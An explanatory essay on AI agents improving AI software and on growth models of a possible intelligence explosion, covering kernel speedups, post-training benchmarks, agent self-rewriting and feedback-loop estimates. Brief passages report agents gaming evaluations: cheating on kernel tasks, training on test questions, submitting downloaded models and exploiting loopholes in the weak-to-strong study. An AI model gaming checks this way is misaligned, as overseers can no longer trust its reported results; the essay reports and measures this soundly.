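AlphaEvolve's rates are higher partly because its task was easier. It only had to improve a number, and most of its improvements were small. For example, it showed that 593 equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. Of the 67 problems in the later set, it improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8. The two sets may overlap.

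### What a failed attempt costs

Even a success rate of 3% can be good enough if failures are cheap. The average cost of a discovery is:

cost per discovery = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

In the FrontierMath Erdős test, each attempt could cost up to $300, and checking a finished proof by computer cost almost nothing. At a success rate of 3%, that is at most $10,000 per solution. If an AI system instead proposed changes to a training method, and each change took a $1 million training run to test, the same success rate would mean a cost of about $33 million per useful change, almost all of it for testing.

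Developers save compute by testing ideas on small models first and trying only the best ones on large models, just as AlphaEvolve runs easy tests before hard ones. This works if results on small models predict results on large ones. Small tests can miss improvements that depend on scale, such as residual connections, which matter mainly in very deep networks.

### Parts of AI software that resemble mathematics

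A new kernel is almost as easy to check as a proof, because researchers can compare its output with the old version's and time both. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the matrix-multiplication kernels used to train Gemini by 23% on average, by changing how the kernel divides large matrices into smaller tiles. The change could not affect the answer, so only the speed needed testing. AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers several months. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a program for computing attention, by 32%. The researchers compared the outputs of the old and new code on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input.

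A matrix kernel that ran 23% faster shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The speedup cut the kernel's running time by 19%, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Inference code is just as easy to test and has similar limits, since the same chips have to do most of the arithmetic.

Some software for running data centres is also easy to test. Google wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a four-term formula for deciding which machine should take each new job. The researchers tested it in a simulator on records of past workloads, then checked it on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used. The formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources after the company adopted it everywhere.

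As in mathematics, an AI system can beat the best human work without a new idea, in this case by writing faster kernels. The TriMul kernel is part of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In January 2026 an AI method called TTT-Discover produced a version more than 15% faster than the best human ones. The expert engineers who had set the task, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, said the AI's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

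Architectures and training recipes are much harder to test than mathematical proofs or algorithms. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for AlphaEvolve to spend about 100 compute-hours testing each candidate. A frontier training run on 200,000 chips for three months, as assumed in the estimate for Mythos, uses about 430 million chip-hours. A test at even 1% of that scale would take 4.3 million, roughly 43,000 times as much as AlphaEvolve's test. The result would also be less final than a correct proof, since comparisons of Muon and AdamW have had different winners under different conditions.

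Prompting and scaffolding are in between. A developer can test a change by running a finished model on a benchmark, with no new training, but a higher score may only mean that the change suits that benchmark. Some training methods also contain a mathematical problem that an AI system could work on separately. The Muon optimizer, for instance, uses a quick approximation of a matrix calculation, and a system like AlphaEvolve could look for a more accurate approximation without training any models. Developers would still need a training run to find out whether the greater accuracy improved the optimizer.

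## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI software

Since 2024, researchers have given AI agents increasingly ambitious work on AI software, from adjusting the settings of a small training program to answering open research questions. The agents usually improve on their starting version and sometimes beat people. As in mathematics, these results alone do not show that the improvements were beyond human ability. The significance of an improvement depends largely on how hard people had already searched and whether it also works in larger models.

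### Tuning a small training program

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program gives an agent one H100 chip and the code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes and keeps the change if the loss is lower. Over about two days in March 2026, an agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the changes it kept together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. If all 20 contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

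Karpathy had not found any of these changes himself, and he said they improved nanochat. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that they also improved a model twice as deep. But most were small adjustments, such as new values for the constants in AdamW. Some only changed the random seed, which sets the model's starting values, so any gain was probably luck. Karpathy said that this was not yet groundbreaking research and that the agents seemed "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

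*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether this kind of tuning needs a language model at all. When every method had to choose from the same list of settings, older tuning programs with no built-in knowledge of language models did better than the agents. One of them, CMA-ES, tries random combinations of settings and gradually concentrates on the region with the best results. The best method combined CMA-ES with a language model, which needed only 0.8 billion parameters. When agents could edit the code freely, only larger models could compete with the older programs. The improvements that autoresearch found were therefore probably within human reach, but people had not tried them because running hundreds of five-minute trials requires more patience than insight.

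METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, compares AI agents with people given the same amount of time. It contains seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a kernel, and METR recruited 61 experts to attempt them. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Cunningham and Shetty point out that their apple-picking model implies roughly this pattern, in which agents advance faster at first but stop sooner.

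Today's agents are far more capable than those tested in RE-Bench, so people would need much longer to overtake them, if they could at all. But people did overtake the earlier agents when given more time, so an agent's lead over people who worked for a few hours is weak evidence that it can find improvements people would miss if they worked longer.

### Faster code

Four of the records in the nanoGPT speedrun credit AI systems. One entry, from Hiverge, saved about 1.2% of the training time by replacing slow Python loops with library calls. Another, from an AI system called Locus, saved about 0.9% by merging two operations on the chip. Both used standard techniques that apply to many programs, and Cunningham and Shetty consider them shallow compared with Muon. But each saved about as much time as a typical human record at that stage of the contest.

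Agents have since done better on the same kind of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched many training configurations for the speedrun and beat its human baseline.

The largest speedup comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

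A figure like 52 depends heavily on how slow the original code was. In AlgoTune, a test of speeding up numerical programs, an agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library, a change any specialist would know how to make. Human contestants made the nanoGPT speedrun about 32 times faster over two years. Anthropic's result shows that Claude works much faster than a person on such tasks. To find out whether Claude can also speed up code more than a person can, researchers would have to give people weeks with the same code instead of hours.

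The open contest for the TriMul kernel, in which TTT-Discover beat the best human entries, comes closer to such a test. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, against 1,371 for the best human one. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In each of 50 rounds, an openly available language model wrote 512 kernels, and TTT-Discover timed them. It then trained the model on these attempts, giving most weight to the fastest, because only the best kernel counts in a contest. The search cost about $500.

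TTT-Discover's kernel later lost its lead. *EurekAgent* (2026) retimed the contest's leading entries on a single A100, an older chip. The fastest entry beat TTT-Discover's kernel, and a kernel by EurekAgent, another AI system, beat both. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) gives a time of 1,128 microseconds for the leading public entry, which people or another AI system may have written. TTT-Discover's strategy also resembled that of the best human entries, so nothing suggests that people could not have written its kernel.

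### An agent that rewrites its own code

The company Weco built AIDE² to automatically improve an agent's scaffolding (the program around the language model). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for several AI tasks on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version only if its solutions score higher on data that the research agent never saw.

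In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final AI-written version matched or beat the engineers' agent. On a separate set of kernel tasks, it cheated in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

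Eight days is impressive compared with two years, but the search began from a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent, so it already had much of the human design. The changes that looked most useful were also familiar. The new agent used a formula from 2002 to divide its effort between refining the best solution and exploring others, and it gave the language model short summaries instead of the full history. One of its additions, a rule for ignoring lucky high scores, never changed which solution it chose. Weco's engineers could have made all these changes, though they had not found this combination.

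Weco also tested whether an improved agent was better at producing further improvements. It used a version from halfway through the search to run the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent, with three runs of each. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference between the agents. Wen (2026) surveyed the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and similarly concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones, but that no study has established that such improvement reliably speeds up.

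### Post-training

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to post-train a small language model for a particular benchmark. Each agent did this for every combination of four models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The original models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. Part of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the expected form, because just showing the original models a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%.

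Agents are quickly getting better at this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

In a few cases the agents beat the developers. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, which means writing the exact command that another program needs. Google's own version scored 67%. Google used far more computing power, but it wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to do well on one test. A human team with the same narrow goal might have done as well. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. When the organisers' AI judge detected cheating, it gave the run the original model's score.

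Two experiments in November 2026 changed models without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's parameters, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Two weeks later, a group from the University of Illinois and five other universities reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited itself. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions.

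People rarely adjust individual parameters by hand, so the method is unusual, but people may still be able to get the same result in other ways. Such a large effect from a small edit suggests that the small model already had much of the ability but didn't show it, and ordinary training might have brought it out too.

### Learning rules designed by machines

Tuning usually helps one model at a time, but a better learning rule can help every model trained afterwards. Programs were already finding such rules before today's agents existed. In 2023, researchers at Google searched a huge number of short programs for a better optimizer and found one they named Lion. At each step, Lion changes every parameter by the same amount and uses recent training data only to decide the direction. It needs less memory than AdamW and reduced the computing power needed to train some image models. Google adopted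 it to predict ad clicks, but AdamW remained the usual choice for language models. People had published a very similar rule, Signum, in 2018, so Lion was clearly not far beyond what people could find themselves.

The next year Sakana AI, working with the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, had a language model invent formulas for learning from people's preferences. In each round the model received the scores of earlier formulas and wrote new ones. The best, DiscoPOP, mixes two existing formulas. It performed as well as the best human designs or slightly better, and a popular training library includes it as an option.

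The strongest result of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had many agents learn to play games while a second neural network determined how each agent updated itself. They adjusted the second network so that the agents learned to earn more reward. The resulting learning rule beat every published rule on a standard set of Atari games, on which specialists had competed for about a decade. It also beat several leading methods on games that weren't used to find it.

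Oh's group designed the space of possible rules and the method for searching it. The machine then adjusted far more numbers than a person could set by hand, based on far more experience than a person could study. It probably found a rule that no person would have written down, because the rule is a neural network and not a short formula. But the games take much less compute to learn than language, so the result does not establish that the rule would improve a frontier language model.

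Newer systems propose changes to language models themselves. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that designed a version of attention that gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, compared with 0.34 for an earlier human improvement. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always supplied the initial goal and core ideas. A gain of less than one point on one benchmark is also little evidence for judging a network design.

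### Whether agents change how a model learns

An agent asked to improve a training program can change how a run goes, for instance by training for longer, or it can change how the model learns. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change how the model learns. They gave agents ten research programs, each using a different kind of training or model adjustment, and four hours on one B300 chip to improve each program. They then ran the new code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agents could not access.

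The scale runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect score, with the original program at 0.1. The average score across 29 combinations of model and reasoning effort was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than 40% of the attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent made the program worse or submitted nothing that worked.

These numbers make the agents look somewhat weaker than they were. On one task, a score of 1 would require a language model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no model can do. Chi and colleagues also did not test human experts, so nobody knows how much closer to 1 a person could have come in four hours.

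Of the 263 submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 122 changed the learning method and 141 did not. Those that changed it scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest, although this is partly because stronger systems changed the method more often. With more reasoning effort, the proportion of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%.

Even the best submissions used only methods that a human specialist would have recognised. In one task, a model had to learn a puzzle by reinforcement learning, and the original program solved 17% of new puzzles. Several agents wrote a solver, used it to label the best move in each position and trained the model to imitate those moves. The resulting models solved all of the puzzles. In another task, the program averaged 72 image models with equal weight. One agent followed good research practice by first building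 a way to test a new average in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then using it to compare several known methods of choosing the weights.

### Open research questions

Anthropic gave agents more freedom in a study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would reach with correct answers. The score is:

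gap recovered = (strong model's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the strong model gets 75%, and the best possible result is 80%, then the gap recovered is 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which had been used to develop it. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant.

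The agents led partly because they worked longer. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also only refined existing methods, so nobody knows what they would have found with more time and freedom to try new ones. Some agents also looked for loopholes. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to ignore its teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

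Methods from a follow-up experiment carried over better to large models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 ideas and ended with a training method that used about 2,400 examples, which brought the early version much closer to the one Anthropic released. Some methods from the wider study also worked on models much larger than the ones Claude had developed them on. However, Anthropic had already reached the standard used for comparison by other means, so the experiment could not show an improvement beyond it.

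In all of these experiments, the agents had a score to raise. Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, tested agents without one. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further money for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

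The agents handled the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the human researchers', but the agents gave up on good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

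Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An agent in that study chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty. Agents in 2026 were much better at reaching a target they were given than at choosing what to work on.

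### What would count as a find beyond human reach

To show that AI has found a software improvement beyond human reach, an experiment would have to meet three conditions:

1. The improvement beats the best method that people know, after equally careful tuning of both.
2. Several groups of experts look for an improvement with at least as much time and experiment compute, and find nothing as good.
3. The gain holds in large models and on tasks that played no part in the search.

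The second condition needs several groups because one group can easily miss an improvement within its reach. If each group has a 20% chance of finding a certain improvement in the time allowed, one group will miss it 80% of the time, but fourteen independent groups will all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). The failure of two researchers to match Claude in a week is therefore weak evidence. An open contest such as the speedrun gives better evidence, though its contestants copy one another and so are not independent.

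| Result | Human search for comparison | Evidence that the gain holds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Karpathy's own work on the program | Held on a model twice as deep |
| TTT-Discover's kernel | Open contest | Applies to one operation; a later entry was faster |
| AIDE² | Two years of engineering | Matched or beat the human version on four other benchmarks |
| Oh's reinforcement learning rule | About a decade of published research | Held on new games; unknown for language models |
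| Weak-to-strong supervision | Two researchers for seven days | No significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |

No published result up to December 2026 meets all three conditions. Oh's rule comes closest, because so many specialists had worked on the same games, but those specialists did not have the same computing power or search the same enormous space of rules. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel helped train a frontier model, but it improved something Google's engineers already knew how to improve.

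The lack of such a find is only weak evidence about how many improvements are beyond humans' ability to find. Most of these agents had hours or days and worked on small models, where improvements that depend on scale hardly show. The shadow evaluations also suggest that agents were still worse than good researchers at the less structured parts of the job, so there was little reason to expect them to find much that people cannot.

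The experiments provide more evidence about improvements below that level. The apple-picking model predicts a large jump at human level only if people have already found nearly all the improvements they can. But agents found 20 improvements in a program that Karpathy had tuned himself, and seven in an agent derived from Weco's earlier work. People had evidently missed many easy improvements, at least in small and recent programs. If frontier training software is similar, AI progress could speed up well before agents surpass the best researchers, and the change when they do would be less abrupt. However, frontier companies have searched their own software much harder, and the weak-to-strong method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that an easy improvement on a small model may not help a large one.

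## Would each improvement speed up the next? Models of the feedback loop

AI agents have already found improvements in software that people had worked on for years. An improvement can make the next AI researchers better or cheaper to run, which speeds up the search, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have long studied a similar balance in human research, and forecasters have adapted the economists' standard equation to AI.

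### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which most researchers measure by algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. E is the amount of research labour, human or AI. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

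Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of progress in proportion to the level already reached:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, E is constant while A keeps rising, so growth slows whenever β is above zero. A field can then keep growing at a steady rate only by adding researchers. Each doubling of E multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ, and each doubling of A multiplies the bottom by 2^β. The two balance when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. (In steady growth, yearly effort and cumulative effort double at the same rate, so either will do.)

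When AI does all the research, E depends on A. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E is then a constant k times A, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If r, or λ/β, is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it gradually falls. The equation doesn't account for any shortage of data or experiment compute.

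### A worked example

For their illustration, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, as doublings have recently. Nine doublings then take:

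4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that once took a year would take about five weeks.

A modest change in λ reverses the result. If λ were 0.81 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.8, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
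| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | the same | 0.3 times |

In the last column, AI still becomes 512 times as efficient, but it takes over six years and progress keeps slowing.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If λ is instead 0.6 and r is still 1.39, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of 17 months. It also requires 20 doublings, or a millionfold gain in efficiency, compared with nine doublings in the original example. Software might reach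 its limits before then.

Taken literally, the equation implies infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1. In the original example, the doublings shorten so fast that an unlimited number would fit into 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He points out that the equation treats feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps that each take time. If every step takes at least some minimum time, progress can still accelerate enormously but cannot become infinite. The ninth doubling in the example would take about 16 days, while training a frontier model can take three months or more.

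### Where the estimates of r come from

In a field that grows steadily, researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method for AI software in Forethought's March 2025 report. They judged that the efficiency of both training and running language models doubled about every six months, probably faster than research effort was growing.

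Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a finding that the staff of AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared. With that figure for research effort, the published estimates of efficiency growth give very different values of r, so the answer depends heavily on which estimate is used.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r |
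|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, up to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 0.85 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.25 |
| Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.05 |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 for all of training | 10-fold | 2.63 |

This comparison is rough because several of the efficiency estimates cover earlier years than the staff figure. But the range includes both fading progress and rapid acceleration.

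Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more careful estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research effort, and fitted the growth equation to the field's rate of progress. Their central values of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

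Computer chess has much better data on progress, because regular ratings measure how well each program plays. Tadepalli lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for chess, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The field with the best measurements therefore has a central value below 1, though chess programs differ greatly from language models.

Paper counts are a poor measure of the work behind language models. Companies publish little of what they do, and ideas also come from other fields. Residual connections, for example, came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation, using OpenAI's staff and computing power as the research inputs. In continuous growth rates, efficiency rose by 1.1 a year, computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its estimated share of research spending:

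1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is half their estimate of 1.89 from papers on language models. They calculate that if computing power stopped growing while AI labour multiplied, all their values of r could fall by a further factor of three, which would put them all below 1.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power grew throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from this extra computing power. That would make r look too high, especially if the improvements were scale-dependent. Ho and Whitfill's company figures omit academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. Including it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise r. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and scaffolding, which makes r look too low.

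They also warn against trusting the equation too far. Economists devised it for research workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Even an unlimited number of excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because some discoveries have to come after others.

### Why harder ideas do not rule out acceleration

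Economists have good evidence that progress takes more and more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed growing numbers of researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

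This finding shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. The effort figure reflects spending on equipment as well as people, and r for labour alone would be lower. Even so, chips show that research in a field can get much harder and still produce several doublings for each doubling of effort.

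Better chips did not set off self-sustaining acceleration in chip technology, because they did not replace the people who designed them. The number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them, however fast the chips became. A high r leads to such acceleration only if AI systems can take over the research, so that each gain in software adds to the research workforce.

Also, r may not stay where it has been. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms of all kinds over several decades. For large problems, nearly half of the families of algorithms had hardly improved, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. AI software has been among the faster-moving fields, but Davidson and Houlden expect its returns to become more like those of an ordinary field as it approaches its limits.

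### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In an August 2025 Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used the growth equation to forecast how far AI would advance after AI research is fully automated. They held computing power constant and varied three main quantities.

The first is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden imagined an AI company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900 but speed up software progress much less. Five AI researchers they cite gave answers equivalent to a 10-fold or 28-fold speed-up, depending on how the question was put. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. They chose a cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.

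The second quantity is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from an Epoch AI estimate for computer vision and adjusted it in steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Smarter AI researchers are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves AI | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
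| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before full automation | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are far bigger than the difference between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. The third quantity is how far software is from its limits, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. As software approaches those limits, r falls steadily to zero.

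In about 60% of the simulated cases, AI made more than three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at the recent rate, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to computing power. With computing power fixed, software would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year.

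The initial speed-up alone could produce almost the same headline figures. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, it has a 60% chance of being above six. The next table compares the simulation with a case in which software progress stays at its initial pace, with no feedback and no limit.

| Outcome | Simulation | Initial pace held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
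| Ten years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| Three years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| Ten years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the cases where progress accelerates roughly offset those where it fades or runs into limits. The feedback loop matters more for short bursts of progress, doubling the chance of three years of progress in four months. With the median values, acceleration is slow. Even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up, which is based on a handful of survey answers and rough calculations.

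Davidson and Houlden doubt that AI could make 30 years of progress in one year, because they assume that at most 16 orders of magnitude of improvement remain. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, 30 years of progress would take 30. They allow that a completely new approach to AI might get around this limit by producing large gains that do not depend on effective compute.

The simulation may also start too late, because AI systems that fall short of full automation will already have found many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for their successors. In a version that lets AI speed up research gradually, starting from today's systems, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But that version also assumed a higher r and more room for improvement, so the increase does not show that a gradual start makes progress faster.

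### Whether the loop is strong enough today

AI doesn't have to do all the research for progress to feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that applies to partial automation. They divide the feedback loop into three links, and measure each by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises.
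2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, AI can sustain its own acceleration without more people or computing power. A low elasticity can cancel out a high one. For example, if AI became far more capable but still had to wait for people to approve every experiment, the second elasticity would be small and so would the product.

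Cunningham and colleagues put the first elasticity at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the third with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which past models suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the condition to hold. Each extra point would need to make AI research about 15% more productive. The 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would then roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

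One estimate of the current value comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16-point gain accounted for that fourfold increase, each point would raise productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about half, and the product of the three elasticities would be about 0.56.

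The true figure could be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If productivity had only doubled, each point would be worth about 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. If that effect had risen steadily from zero and produced the same fourfold gain, the latest point would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. The estimate therefore suggests that AI was not accelerating its own progress over the period as a whole, but it does not rule out that the condition holds now.

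The threshold also depends on the first elasticity, which is uncertain. Each point would need to be worth only about 8% if that elasticity were 1.9 instead of 1, and about 22% if it were 0.7.

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there, because AI may be able to speed up only part of training. If AI makes one of two equally costly parts ten times as efficient, further gains in that part add so little to overall efficiency that a product of 1.5 falls to about 0.3. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other part.

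Acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. AI systems could become much better at writing fast code, and so at improving themselves, while improving more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or long experience. Anyone judging by the pace of algorithmic progress would then overestimate how quickly AI was changing everything else.

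### Several loops at once

AI can improve other parts of AI development besides software. It can help design better chips, and companies that sell more AI services can buy more chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) shows how such loops combine. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both draw on it.

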